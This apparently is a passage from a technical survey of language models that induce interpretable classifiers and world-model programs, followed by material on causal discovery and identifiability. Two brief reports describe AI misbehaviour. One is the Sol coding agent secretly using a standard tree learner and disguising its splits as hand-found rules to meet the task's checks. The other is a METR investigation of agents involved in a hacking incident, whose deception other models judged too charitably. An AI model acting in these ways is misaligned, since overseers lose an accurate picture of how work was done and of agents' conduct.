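When both methods were limited to 100 cases per round, CLIPPER had lower error than SLIPPER at all nine training sizes tested. When SLIPPER searches all the training cases, as it normally does, it overtakes the version of CLIPPER without hints at about 500 training cases. With hints, CLIPPER stays ahead until 2,000. But the hints come from SLIPPER's search, so that version combines the two methods and doesn't show that a language model makes discrete search unnecessary.

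The gaps are also small, and other readable models do about as well. At 1,200 cases, a sum of 15 one-split trees had an error of 21.7%, the same as CLIPPER with hints. CLIPPER's rule sets are short enough to inspect, with medians between 4.5 and 13.5 rules depending on the version and training size.

Asking for a complete classifier in one request worked less well, and more training data didn't help. The loop matters more than SLIPPER's weights. When Kumar and colleagues removed the cases each rule covered, as RIPPER does, instead of reweighting them, the language model's rules had an error of 22.5% at 1,200 cases, almost the same as with reweighting.

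CLIPPER's lead was much larger on text. On five tasks, two on spam and three on whether reviews were positive, it had an average error of 14.8% with 750 training cases, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER. Part of this lead came from regular expressions, which can match phrases, numbers and word order, whereas SLIPPER can test only whether a word is present. But CLIPPER's average error rose only to 16.4% when it was limited to the same kind of test. A language model can group "awful" with "dreadful" before seeing any training cases for the task, while SLIPPER has to learn about each word from reviews that contain it.

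The lead didn't extend to every text task. One exception was choosing which of 55 medical calculators a doctor would need, based on a patient's notes. With the largest training set, CLIPPER was right 28.5% of the time and SLIPPER 30.9%.

RuleChef, another recent system, also has a language model write rules from examples, but the model writes a small set at the start and then revises the whole set. Kumar and colleagues compared RuleChef with CLIPPER on sorting customers' questions to a bank into five categories. With 200 training questions and the same language model, CLIPPER with coverage queries had an error of 8.0%, and RuleChef had an error of 39.7%. RuleChef had usually replaced its first rules with one broad pattern for each category, and its patterns matched only about half of the test questions.

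The researchers also gave the whole task to general-purpose coding agents, which can inspect all the data and run their own code. With 250 training cases, the best of these, OpenAI's Sol model, had an error of 22.9%, compared with 23.5% for CLIPPER in the same test. One CLIPPER run on a table costs about $0.04, while four of the other agents cost between $0.39 and $1.02 per run.

Sol's error was lower at first, at 20.7%, because it installed a package of standard learning algorithms in 10 of its 24 runs. In one run it fitted a decision tree and copied the splits into if-then statements. Its error rose to 22.9% after the researchers explicitly banned this. The copied rules met every requirement for the finished classifier, so a reader could not tell from them whether a language model or an ordinary tree learner had found the pattern.

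### What the names contribute

Kumar and colleagues attribute CLIPPER's results to the language model's background knowledge. To test this, they replaced the names of all datasets, features, categories and classes with meaningless identifiers, so that "marital status: married" might become "a05: v2". They left numerical values unchanged. With 250 training cases, the average error over all eight tables rose from 22.7% to 23.8%.

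SLIPPER does not use names, and its error on the same tables was 23.1%. CLIPPER's error was slightly lower than SLIPPER's when it was given the names and slightly higher when it was not, which suggests that its whole advantage at this training size comes from the names.

The names didn't help on every table. Removing them lowered the error from 19.0% to 16.8% on the college table and from 6.1% to 5.4% on the stroke table. Both changes are only about twice their standard error, so they could be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that familiar names sometimes lead a language model to propose plausible rules that the data don't support.

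The renaming test can't separate knowledge of the world from memory of the dataset, because both depend on the names. A language model might know that married graduates tend to earn more, or it might recognise the income table, which researchers have used as a public test for decades, and recall which rules work on it. A rule with four conditions is too short to store the labels of individual test cases, but memories of published analyses could still lead the model to choose features and thresholds that suit the entire dataset, including the held-out part. Held-out error would then underestimate the error on new data.

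Results on a dataset whose labels the model can't have seen are better evidence. Kumar and colleagues used 1,138 abstracts of economics papers, labeled by whether each paper used machine learning. The labels appeared online after the language model's training data ended, although the abstracts are older. With 750 training abstracts, CLIPPER had an error of 6.9% and SLIPPER 8.4%. When CLIPPER could test only for single words, its error rose to 9.0%. With 50 training abstracts, however, this restricted version had an error of 13.6%, compared with 17.7% for SLIPPER. On this dataset, background knowledge helped most when there was little data, and CLIPPER's lead with 750 abstracts came from regular expressions, which can describe more than single words.

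### Prompts inside a tree

CLIPPER's rules can test only what code can compute, which makes them unsuitable for photographs. *Large Language Models Are Interpretable Learners* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the language model in the finished classifier. Its LLM-Symbolic Programs are trees in which each node holds a prompt in plain English. A language model applies the prompt to the case, and its answer determines the next branch.

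Learning resembles growing a decision tree. At the root, a language model receives labelled cases and summarises the patterns it finds as rules, which become the prompt. The program sorts the training cases by the answers this prompt produces and makes a branch for each answer. It then writes a new prompt from the cases in the branch with the most errors. It grows several trees in parallel, so one poor prompt near the root doesn't necessarily spoil the result.

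Wang and colleagues took screenshots of creatures from *Palworld*, a video game released after their models' training data ended, to avoid memorised images. The trees' accuracy averaged 95.7% over seven small sets of creatures when GPT-4V wrote the prompts, compared with 84.3% for ProtoTree, a neural network that compares parts of an image with stored patches. People who applied the written rules themselves were right 90.4% of the time, and people who used ProtoTree's patches were right 72.7% of the time.

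A person can read each prompt, but not the computation the network uses to decide whether a creature fits it. The trees are therefore not interpretable classifiers in the sense used here. The results from people show that the rules work without the network, but not that the network applies them as people do. If a prompt mentions a flame-shaped tail, the network might instead respond to the orange background in the screenshots. A CLIPPER rule doesn't have this problem, because the text a person reads is the code that runs.

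Running fixed code also removes the language model's own biases from the decision. Kumar and colleagues give an example from METR, which evaluates AI systems. In a 2026 investigation of AI agents that had taken part in a hacking incident, METR's researchers worked with other agents to write simple regular expressions for sorting messages, because they had noticed that language models tended to describe the agents' reasoning and deception too charitably.

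### Clinical rules and their reasons

*Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of the same name for hospital data. The method keeps background knowledge and statistical evidence separate until it writes the first program. One step summarizes each feature and its association with the label. Another gives a language model only the task and the feature names. For each feature, the model outputs an expected relationship with the label, a medical reason, a suggested threshold and a level of confidence.

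The language model uses both sets of notes to write a Python program that either follows branches or adds up points. A comment on each branch explains its rationale. In every later round, the model receives a sample of the training cases that the program got wrong, along with cases that the program got right until the latest revision, and makes a small edit to the thresholds, weights or conditions. The system stores every version that runs, even if it does worse than the one before, and finally selects the version with the best results on separate validation data.

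In one example, the first program for a critical care dataset correctly identified about 95% of the positive cases but only about 15% of the negative ones. The edits gradually reduced the false alarms, and the system selected the tenth version.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain the results on the two main datasets, which Xu and colleagues report were not in the language models' training data. One is a private critical care database. The other, used to predict depression from chemicals in the blood, comes from UK Biobank, which charges for access. With ten training cases, the models' programs reached an F1 score of 0.685 on the critical care data, compared with 0.520 for CORELS. On the depression data, the scores were 0.623 and 0.411. As the training sets grew, several other methods scored higher than the programs.

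F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the classifier finds. It is a poor guide here because half the test cases are positive, so a program that labels everyone positive scores 0.667. Five language models were compared on the depression data, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, and the best average F1 was 0.664. The programs behind that average found 89.9% of the people with depression but correctly classified only 19.2% of the others, so their accuracy was about 55%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

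The tests with very uneven classes are more convincing, because their results include both kinds of error. Xu and colleagues trained each method on critical care data in which one class was 50 times as common as the other. Only their method got more than 40% of each class right, with either 1,000 or 3,000 training cases. But on the depression data with 3,000 training cases, their programs also became strongly biased towards positive predictions.

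Xu and colleagues argue that repeated scoring protects against invented medical claims, since an implausible threshold tends to cause visible errors. This is reasonable for thresholds, but it doesn't apply to the reasons given in the code's comments. In the pneumonia records that Caruana's team studied, a rule that lowers the predicted risk for patients with asthma would score well. A language model could attach a fluent but false explanation to that rule, and scoring would not reveal that the explanation was false. The system checks that the code runs and has the right form, but not that the medical rationale is correct. Xu and colleagues note that a program people can audit may still be causally wrong.

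Medical Heuristic Learning scores whole programs, so a plausible but useless condition can remain in a program that does well for other reasons. If a condition applies to three of 1,000 validation patients, removing it can change the accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, too little to affect which version is selected. To check whether the data support one line of such a program, a reader has to delete the line and run the program again. CLIPPER instead scores each rule separately and rejects those that don't improve the fit.

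### Programs that model an environment

A language model can also write a program that describes how a system changes over time. Such a program is a generative model, because it predicts what someone will observe after each action. The program is harder to learn when part of the system is hidden, for example when a robot can't see behind a wall.

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem with a system called Pinductor. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of a system with hidden states. Pinductor gives a language model a description of the task, ten recorded demonstrations and a list of the variables that make up a state, such as the positions of objects, but never their hidden values. The language model writes code for the initial state, the effect of each action,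 what an observer sees in each state, and the rewards.

Scoring such a program is difficult because nobody tells the system what the hidden states were. Pinductor starts with many guesses about the initial state. It runs each guess through the program with the recorded action, and compares the predicted observation *o*′ with the real one *o*. The guess receives a weight proportional to

exp(−*d*(*o*′, *o*)/κ),

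where *d* measures how different the two observations are and κ sets how much error to tolerate. Suppose κ = 1, and of two guesses one predicts the observation perfectly (*d* = 0) while the other gets both the robot's direction and the object it carries wrong (*d* = 2). Their weights are 1 and 0.14, so after rescaling, the first guess has 88% of the probability. A program scores well if the states it considers likely also predict the recorded observations. The language model then receives the score and the worst mismatches, and revises the code.

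Programs written with a single request to the language model won 8% of episodes in a maze with lava and 5% in one with four rooms. With the full loop of revisions, they won 83% and 80%. In these and other grid worlds, Pinductor did about as well as POMDP Coder, an earlier system that has access to the hidden states during learning.

Pinductor did much worse than POMDP Coder at moving blocks with a gripper, winning 60% of episodes compared with 100%. Six and colleagues traced part of the gap to one rule about what the gripper does at the end of a row. The demonstrations fit more than one version of that rule, so the language model had to guess, and later experience didn't reliably correct a wrong guess. When the researchers sent the same request 50 times, only 36% of the replies contained an exactly correct model of the blocks. A user who receives one readable program can't tell from it that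 another run might have produced a different one.

Active experiments can settle some of these ambiguities. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a system that learns the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. Its language model writes a program that predicts the next observation, and Schema checks that the program correctly predicts every step of the game so far. The model can then use the program to search for a plan without using up moves, either to win or to test an uncertain rule. Schema carries out the plan one move at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction, which becomes new evidence.

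The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many moves it takes compared with first-time human players. Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in its usual coding environment and 99.2% in Schema. In a separate test with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games, the full system scored 72.9%. The score fell to 58.8% when the model had to write its theory in prose instead of code, and to 62.3% when the system did not replay past moves. In one game without replay, a revision to the program improved its predictions on the current level but reduced the share of past moves it could reproduce from 97.7% to 65.2%.

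The largest drop, to 52.4%, came when Schema no longer stopped at wrong predictions. In one game, the language model had assumed that a refuelling station would work repeatedly, although each one worked only once. Both versions of the rule fit the history until a player visits a station twice. Without the check, the agent made 42 more moves after the first wrong prediction and ran out of fuel. Replaying the history can show that a program is wrong, but it can't distinguish between programs that differ only in situations that haven't occurred.

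### Asking an expert

If the process to recover is a rule in someone's head, a learner can ask that person about cases chosen to distinguish between candidate rules. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, propose a method for choosing these cases and prove a limit on how many questions it needs. A typical user knows how to reformat a spreadsheet column but can't write the code to do it.

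A language model generates many programs that fit the examples so far, and its probabilities serve as the prior. The method runs the programs on a fixed sample of inputs and treats those that give the same output on every input as one candidate. It then queries the input whose answer should reduce uncertainty the most, discards the candidates that gave the wrong output, and repeats until one candidate has more than half the remaining probability.

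Suppose a user has shown that "Grace Hopper" should become "G.H." One candidate program takes the initial of every word (probability 0.40), another takes the initials of the first and last words (0.35), and a third takes every capital letter (0.25). Asking about "Ronald McDonald" separates only the capital-letter program from the other two and gives 0.81 bits of information on average, while asking about "Alan Mathison Turing" separates only the first-and-last program and gives 0.93 bits. For "Mary Ann McDonald", the programs return "M.A.M.", "M.M." and "M.A.M.D.", so the user's answer identifies the right candidate and gives 1.56 bits on average.

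The limit on the number of questions depends on how plausible the right answer was at the start. Let *P*\* be the prior probability of the candidate that contains the intended program, and suppose that *P*\* is at most one half and every answer is certain to provide at least γ bits. The number of questions is then at most

⌊(1/γ) · log₂(1/(2*P*\*))⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If *P*\* is one in 1,000 and each answer provides at least one bit, nine questions are enough. If an answer might provide only 0.1 bits, the limit rises to 90.

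A limit on the number of questions doesn't guarantee a correct result. The method returns a wrong candidate exactly when some candidate with a higher prior probability than the intended one fits all the answers. It can therefore return a common rule instead of the unusual one the user had in mind, if the language model assigns the common rule a higher prior and no question separates the two.

When the method does return the right candidate, its program agrees with the intended one on the whole sample of inputs. A further result limits its errors on new inputs from the same source. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample, the error rate is at most

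(ln(1/*P*(*f*)) + ln(1/δ)) / *N*,

where *N* is the sample size and *P*(*f*) is the prior probability of the returned program. For a program with a prior probability of one in a million, a sample of 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 1.7%. The user has to answer only the questions, not label all 1,000 inputs.

Both guarantees concern outputs, so they cover recovering labels but not structure. The proofs also assume that the user always answers correctly and that the method calculates the probabilities exactly. In practice, the method estimates them from a limited number of programs that the language model writes.

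On CodeARC, a benchmark for recovering hidden Python functions by querying them, the method improved accuracy for most of the language models that Chan and Cotterell tested. The largest gain over an agent that chose its own queries was 22 percentage points, and the method used up to 10.5 fewer examples. The prior was the main limit on accuracy, because the language models' probabilities poorly predicted which programs were correct.

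## Conditions under which a fitted model recovers the generating process

Suppose X and Y are variables that are each 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and that agree 80% of the time. In one process that produces such data, a coin toss determines X, and Y then takes the same value as X with probability 0.8 and the opposite value otherwise. In another, the roles of X and Y are reversed. Both processes produce (0, 0) and (1, 1) 40% of the time each, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) 10% each. In both, the best classifier for Y predicts that Y equals X.

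The processes respond differently to an intervention, which replaces the mechanism that normally determines a variable, for example by fixing its value. If someone sets X to 1 in the first process, Y will be 1 in 80% of cases. In the second, Y will still be 1 in half of cases, because Y doesn't depend on X. A third process produces the same data although neither variable affects the other. X and Y each copy a hidden coin toss, independently, with probability 0.887.

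Ni (2026) shows in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* that any table of two categorical variables can be generated in either direction, by drawing X from its overall frequencies and then Y from its frequencies given X, or the other way round. Ni calls a property of a process identified if the property is the same in every model in the assumed class that produces the observed distribution. Assuming a narrower class can therefore identify a direction that the data leave open, but the answer is only as reliable as the reason for narrowing the class.

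### Causal graphs and Markov equivalence

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Each variable is a function of its direct causes and a noise term of its own:

*X*ⱼ = fⱼ(direct causes of *X*ⱼ, *U*ⱼ).

The simplest models have no cycles and independent noise terms, which excludes hidden common causes.

With three or more variables, the data contain some information about the graph. Suppose infection raises temperature, and temperature makes people sweat. Infection and sweating are then correlated, but among patients with the same temperature, knowing who has the infection doesn't help predict who is sweating. The same would be true if both arrows pointed the other way, or if temperature caused both infection and sweating. It would not be true if infection and sweating both caused temperature. For example, flu and hay fever may be unrelated in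 the population, but both cause sneezing, so among people who sneeze, those without hay fever are more likely to have flu.

Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. This happens exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, which are variables where arrows from two unlinked variables meet. The PC algorithm, a standard method, tests for independences, uses them to find the links and colliders, and then adds any other arrows that these imply. On the temperature data it would find two links and no arrows. Suppose the first graph is linear, so that each unit of infection raises temperature by *b* and each unit of temperature raises sweating by *c*. The effect of infection on sweating is then *bc*, while in the other two graphs it is zero. Preferring graphs with fewer arrows doesn't help choose among the three, because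 each has two.

The PC algorithm also assumes that effects never cancel exactly, a condition called faithfulness. If a drug lowers blood pressure directly and raises it by the same amount through a side effect, the drug and blood pressure look independent, and the algorithm removes the link between them. Hidden common causes can also bias estimated effects. In one of Ni's examples, a hidden variable affects both X and Y, and Y affects W. The independences are the same as in the chain from X to Y to W, but a regression of Y on X gives the wrong effect. If the hidden variable's effects all equal 1, its variance is 1, and the variance of X is 2, the regression overstates the effect of X on Y by 0.5, so X appears to have an effect of 0.5 even if it has none.

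### Predicting causes and predicting effects

A classifier that aims only at accuracy should use any feature that carries information about the label, including the label's effects. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) calls predicting a cause from its effects anticausal. Its example is handwriting, where the intention to write a 7 causes the hand's movement and therefore the image. The flu rule is also anticausal, so a drug that lowers a patient's temperature may change the rule's prediction without curing the flu.

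Other useful features are only proxies for a cause. Schölkopf and colleagues mention the correlation between the number of storks and the human birth rate. A good predictor of births might well use the number of storks, although releasing more storks would not change the birth rate. If the data don't include whatever links the two, removing storks from the model would make its predictions worse. A suppressor variable can likewise belong in the best classifier even if it is neither a cause nor an effect of the label.

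The direction of causation matters when conditions change. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism that turns causes into effects is independent of how common the causes are. In the earlier clinic example, one feverish patient in three had flu. Suppose an epidemic raises the share of patients with flu from 10% to 40%, but fever stays as common as before among those with flu (90%) and among the others (20%). Then 36% of all patients have both flu and a fever, and 12% have a fever without flu, so the probability of flu given a fever is 75%. A discriminative model trained before the epidemic would still give one in three, while a generative model would give 75% once its rate of flu was updated. If the features instead cause the label, a change in how common they are does not change P(*y* | *x*).

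The same assumption predicts when unlabelled cases will help a learner. If the features cause the label, their distribution contains no information about the mechanism, so more unlabelled cases do not help. If the features are effects of the label, their distribution may show, for example, two clusters that correspond to the two classes. Schölkopf and colleagues found support for this prediction in results from three earlier studies.

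### Non-Gaussian noise

The linear non-Gaussian acyclic model (LiNGAM), which Shohei Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006, can identify which variables directly cause which, and how strongly, without an experiment. It assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, that there are no cycles, and that the noise terms are independent and not Gaussian. *Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA* (2012) also requires the noise terms to be continuous.

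Let X be −1 or 1 with equal probability, let N be independent noise with the same distribution, and let Y = X + N. Regressing Y on X gives a slope of 1 and leaves the residual N, which is independent of X. Regressing X on Y gives a slope of ½ and leaves the residual X − Y/2. This residual is 0 when Y is 2 or −2 but is −1 or 1 when Y is 0, so it depends on Y even though the two are uncorrelated, as least-squares residuals and predictors always are. Only the regression in the causal direction, Y on X, leaves a residual independent of its predictor. The two regressions can't be told apart by accuracy, since each explains half the variance.

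If X and N were Gaussian, the residual from regressing X on Y would also be independent of Y. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) states that, for two variables, a linear model with independent noise fits in both directions only if X and the noise are Gaussian. For more variables, one version of LiNGAM looks for a variable that is independent of the residuals when the others are regressed on it. It puts that variable first in the causal order, subtracts its contribution from the rest and repeats.

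The method fails if the noise is Gaussian, and it needs a lot of data if the noise is close to Gaussian. Hidden common causes and measurement errors can make its results wrong, because they add noise terms that several variables may share. It also doesn't carry over directly to yes-or-no labels. In the opening example, Y is X with a random 20% of its values flipped, independently of X, but the same description holds with X and Y swapped. Ni warns that some assumptions that identify a direction when variables have several categories no longer do so when there are only two.

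Other assumptions about noise can replace non-Gaussianity. In 2014 Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann proved that a linear Gaussian graph is identifiable if all the noise terms have the same variance. Suppose Y = X + N, where X and N each have a variance of 1. Y has a variance of 2, so ordering the variables by variance correctly puts X first. But if someone records Y in units twice as large, its variance falls to 0.5 and the same rule reverses the arrow. Rescaling every variable to a variance of 1, a routine step in data analysis, removes the information the rule relies on.

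In an additive noise model, the effect equals some possibly curved function of the cause plus independent noise. Except in cases such as the linear Gaussian one, the model fits in at most one direction. Schölkopf and colleagues note that if it fits in neither, the noise may not be additive or the variables may share a hidden cause.

### Stability across environments

If a relationship is causal, it should stay the same when other parts of the system change. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a method for finding the direct causes of one target variable. It needs data from at least two environments, such as different hospitals or experimental conditions, but the user doesn't have to know what differs between them. In the linear version, the target in each environment *e* is

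*Y*ᵉ = μ + γ · *X*ᵉ + εᵉ,

where the weights γ are the same everywhere and are non-zero only for the direct causes. The noise has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of those causes.

Invariant causal prediction fits a regression on each set of features and checks whether the weights and residuals are the same in all environments. It rejects the sets that fail and returns the features common to all the remaining sets. For a yes-or-no label, the test can compare the residuals of a logistic regression.

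Suppose dust exposure damages workers' lungs, and lung damage makes them breathless. Damage equals exposure plus noise, and breathlessness equals damage plus noise, with a variance of 1 for each noise term. Exposure has a variance of 1 in factory A and 3 in factory B. With unlimited data, the tests for predicting damage would give these results:

| Features used | Factory A | Factory B | Result |
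|---|---|---|---|
| None | residual variance 2 | residual variance 4 | Rejected |
| Exposure | weight 1, residual variance 1 | same | Kept |
| Breathlessness | weight 0.67 | weight 0.80 | Rejected |
| Both | weights 0.5 and 0.5, residual variance 0.5 | same | Kept |

Exposure is the only feature in both remaining sets, so the procedure returns exposure alone. If the test rejects the set of true causes with probability at most α, the procedure returns no false causes with probability at least 1 − α. This is because whenever the set of true causes survives, it contains every feature common to all surviving sets.

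Peters and colleagues applied the method to yeast genes. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in cells where researchers had knocked out some other gene than in normal cells, which ruled out the empty set. After they accounted for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant. YPL273W is therefore a candidate cause, and the procedure returns it if every set that passes includes it.

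The guarantee limits the risk of naming false causes, but the procedure can still miss true ones. With a single environment, the empty set always passes, and the procedure returns nothing. The same happens if the two factories differ only in how noisy the breathlessness readings are, because lung damage then has the same distribution in both. The guarantee fails if an environment changes the target's own mechanism, for example if factory B treats lung damage. A relationship can also be stable because everyone follows the same practice. If every hospital sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, the link between asthma and surviving pneumonia would be stable.

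Testing every subset of features is slow, since 20 features already have more than a million subsets. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, proved that no fast method works in general unless P = NP. Even with two environments, linear relationships and exact knowledge of all the covariances, it is NP-hard to decide whether some non-empty set of features gives the same non-zero weights in both environments. Finding the best linear predictor from the same information takes only routine arithmetic.

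Stable models can also predict less well. In the factories, exposure alone leaves twice the residual variance of exposure and breathlessness together. Gu and colleagues give the example of telling cows from camels in photographs. If 95% of the animals in one environment stand on their usual background (grass for cows, sand for camels) and 70% do in another, a stable model ignores the background. It then does worse than necessary wherever more than half the animals are on their usual background. Their own method minimises

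average squared error + γ · Σⱼ *w*ⱼ|βⱼ|,

where *w*ⱼ is larger for features whose use makes the fitted predictions vary more between environments. Setting γ to zero gives the most predictive model, and under further conditions a large γ gives the causal one.

Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle*, proved that three environments, one base and two auxiliary, can identify the whole graph, however many variables it has. Earlier results needed more environments as the graph grew, or strong assumptions such as Gaussian noise. The mechanisms can have almost any form, provided they are invertible and the same in every environment. With two variables, the proof uses the gradient of the data's log density. Subtracting each auxiliary environment's gradient from the base environment's cancels a term that comes from the shared mechanism. For the effect, the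 ratio of the two differences depends only on the effect's own noise, so it is independent of the cause, whereas the ratio for the cause generally depends on both noise terms, so it isn't independent of the effect.

This result is much more general than LiNGAM, but it assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that the noise in every variable changes between environments. Montagna and Locatello compare their setting to natural experiments, such as a well-known study of employment in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage, and Pennsylvania, which didn't. A single change in the law would not normally alter the noise in every variable. Montagna and Locatello show that it is possible to detect from data when some noise terms haven't changed, but they don't establish how much of the graph is then identifiable. They tested their algorithm only on synthetic data.

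### Experiments

Interventions can reveal the direction of causation without assumptions about the shape of the noise. In the infection example, infection raises temperature and temperature causes sweating, so if researchers could assign people's temperatures at random, sweating would change and infection would not. If temperature caused both, both would change. If sweating raised temperature and temperature led to infection, only infection would change. One experiment would therefore distinguish the three equivalent graphs. Random assignment also removes the influence of hidden common causes on the variable that the researchers set.

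Experiments have other limits. Nobody can assign a patient's age, and doctors would not send patients with asthma home at random to correct a model of pneumonia. A treatment may change more than its intended target, as when a drug that lowers temperature also dries the skin. Many interventions are "soft", meaning they alter a mechanism without cutting the variable off from its usual causes, and these interventions need a different analysis.

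Fewer experiments than variables can be enough if each experiment can change several variables at once. The standard condition, described in *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026), is that for any two variables, some experiment changes the first but not the second, and another does the reverse. Ten experiments can meet this condition for 252 variables if each variable changes in exactly five of them and no two variables share the same five. The number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables.

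### Hidden variables

Many processes depend on variables that nobody recorded, such as the size and position of an object in a photograph. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled observations alone can't identify such variables, even if the variables are independent of each other.

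A special case shows why. Let *z*₁ be an object's size and *z*₂ its brightness, both on a scale where they are independent and Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Define

*u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *u*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2.

The new variables *u*₁ and *u*₂ are also independent and Gaussian, with the same mean and variance. A program that draws images from size and brightness can draw the same images, equally often, from *u*₁ and *u*₂ by first converting them to size and brightness. But changing *u*₁ alone changes both the size and the brightness. Locatello and colleagues proved that infinitely many such alternatives exist for any independent hidden variables with a density, not only Gaussian ones.

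The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random starts for each setting. The random start and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not reliably pick out the good models without labels for the true variables. Under the theorem, a method can still succeed on a particular dataset, but only if its assumptions happen to suit the data.

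One such assumption concerns how the hidden variables affect the measurements. Suppose four symptoms each depend on the severity of a single infection, *H*, plus independent noise, so that *X*ᵢ = λᵢ*H* + εᵢ. The covariance of symptoms *i* and *j* is then λᵢλⱼ times the variance of *H*, and therefore

cov(*X*₁, *X*₂) · cov(*X*₃, *X*₄) = cov(*X*₁, *X*₃) · cov(*X*₂, *X*₄).

If the λs are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the variance of *H* is 1, the two sides are 2 × 12 and 3 × 8, which both equal 24. The two sides would usually differ if there were two separate hidden causes, so the data can provide evidence against a single hidden cause. The data can't determine the scale of *H*, since doubling *H* and halving every λ would produce the same data. With several hidden causes, the data may also be insufficient to determine which symptoms depend on which cause.

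Changes between environments provide more information. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows the hidden variables to produce the observations through almost any smooth, invertible function, and doesn't require knowing which variables change. If each hidden variable is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, and the environments vary enough, the full graph of hidden variables is identifiable. The number of environments needed grows with the number of variables and links.

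The hidden variables are not fully identifiable. The learner may recover a variable mixed with any of its direct causes that also directly cause everything the variable affects. For example, if the hidden graph consists only of an arrow from infection to fever, the learner can recover the arrow, but the variable it recovers for fever may be any of many mixtures of fever and infection.

Lee and colleagues get a stronger result by assuming more. In their model, the hidden variables affect each other linearly, and the observations are weighted sums of those variables with no added noise. The number of environments needed again grows only with the logarithm of the number of hidden variables, even if nobody knows which variables each intervention changed. Their method recovers the graph and the variables, and they prove how its errors shrink as the data grow. The recovered variables have no names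 and no fixed order or scale, so someone still has to work out which one represents fever, for example.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two models that make the same predictions with different hidden variables. It gives conditions that guarantee that one model's variables can be expressed in terms of the other's. This makes it possible to translate between the models, but both could still be wrong about causes.

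### What simplicity guarantees

When several models fit the data, people often choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Learning theory supports this choice with a guarantee about prediction. Suppose a learner chooses among *M* rules, fixed in advance, using *m* training cases from the same source as future cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of every rule is within

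√( ln(2*M*/δ) / (2*m*) )

of its training error. With 1,000 rules, 800 patients and δ = 0.05, this margin is about eight percentage points, so a rule with a training error of 12% has a true error of at most about 20%. With 10¹² rules, the margin is 14 points.

The margin depends on how many rules the learner could have chosen, not on how short or readable they are. A thousand long, arbitrary rules would get the same guarantee as a thousand short ones. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) concludes that the 1987 paper "Occam's Razor", which measures simplicity by the length of each hypothesis's code, is not really about the razor. Short codes improve the guarantee because there are few of them.

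For infinite sets of rules, the VC dimension replaces the number of rules. It is the largest number of cases the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "flu if the temperature is above *t*" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single patient either label, but no such rule labels the cooler of two patients as having flu and the warmer as not having it.

In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) uses such results to defend simplicity. If a set of rules is simple enough, the rule with the lowest training error will, with high probability, have a true error close to both its training error and the lowest true error in the set. If the set contains only bad rules, the training error will probably be high. The same reasoning supports a compromise between fit and simplicity, as in the scores for sparse trees. Sterkenburg stresses that the argument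 doesn't assume that the truth is simple.

The argument also gives no reason to conclude that the truth is simple. In the opening example, both directions lead to the same one-line classifier with the same 20% error, so a bound on that error can't favour either. The bound also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the training data. Interventions would distinguish the two processes, but they break this assumption. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more sceptical, objecting that "simplicity" is vague and its relevance to decisions unclear.

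A formal preference for simple or probable models can even create a direction from nothing. Ni warns that this can happen when someone gives Markov-equivalent graphs separate priors. Suppose that among 100 cases, X is 1 in ten and Y is 1 in 50. A Bayesian might compare "X causes Y" with "Y causes X" by giving every unknown probability in each model a uniform prior, which looks neutral. Whatever the relationship between X and Y, the calculation favours "X causes Y" by

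(51 × 51) / (91 × 11) ≈ 2.6 to 1.

This preference arises only because X is the more lopsided variable. With 10,000 cases in the same proportions, the ratio is still only about 2.8, because the additional data contain no evidence about direction. Priors that give equivalent graphs the same score on every dataset remove the preference.

### Wrong models that predict well

Each route to recovery assumes that the true process belongs to a certain class of models. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt calls a model mis-specified if no setting of its parameters matches the true distribution. Unlike overfitting, this problem doesn't go away with more data.

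Steinhardt's first example is a straight line fitted to a curve. If *y* = *x*² and the values of *x* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line has a slope of 1 and explains 94% of the variance in *y*. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 3, the best line has a slope of 5 and explains more than 99%. Both lines predict well where they were fitted, but a researcher who reads the slope as "the effect of *x*" will get a different answer depending on which data were collected. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (Andrews, Chen and Tecchio, 2025) describes a related problem in economics. When a misspecified model has more conditions than it needs to determine its parameters, different fitting methods estimate different quantities, rather than the same quantity with different precision.

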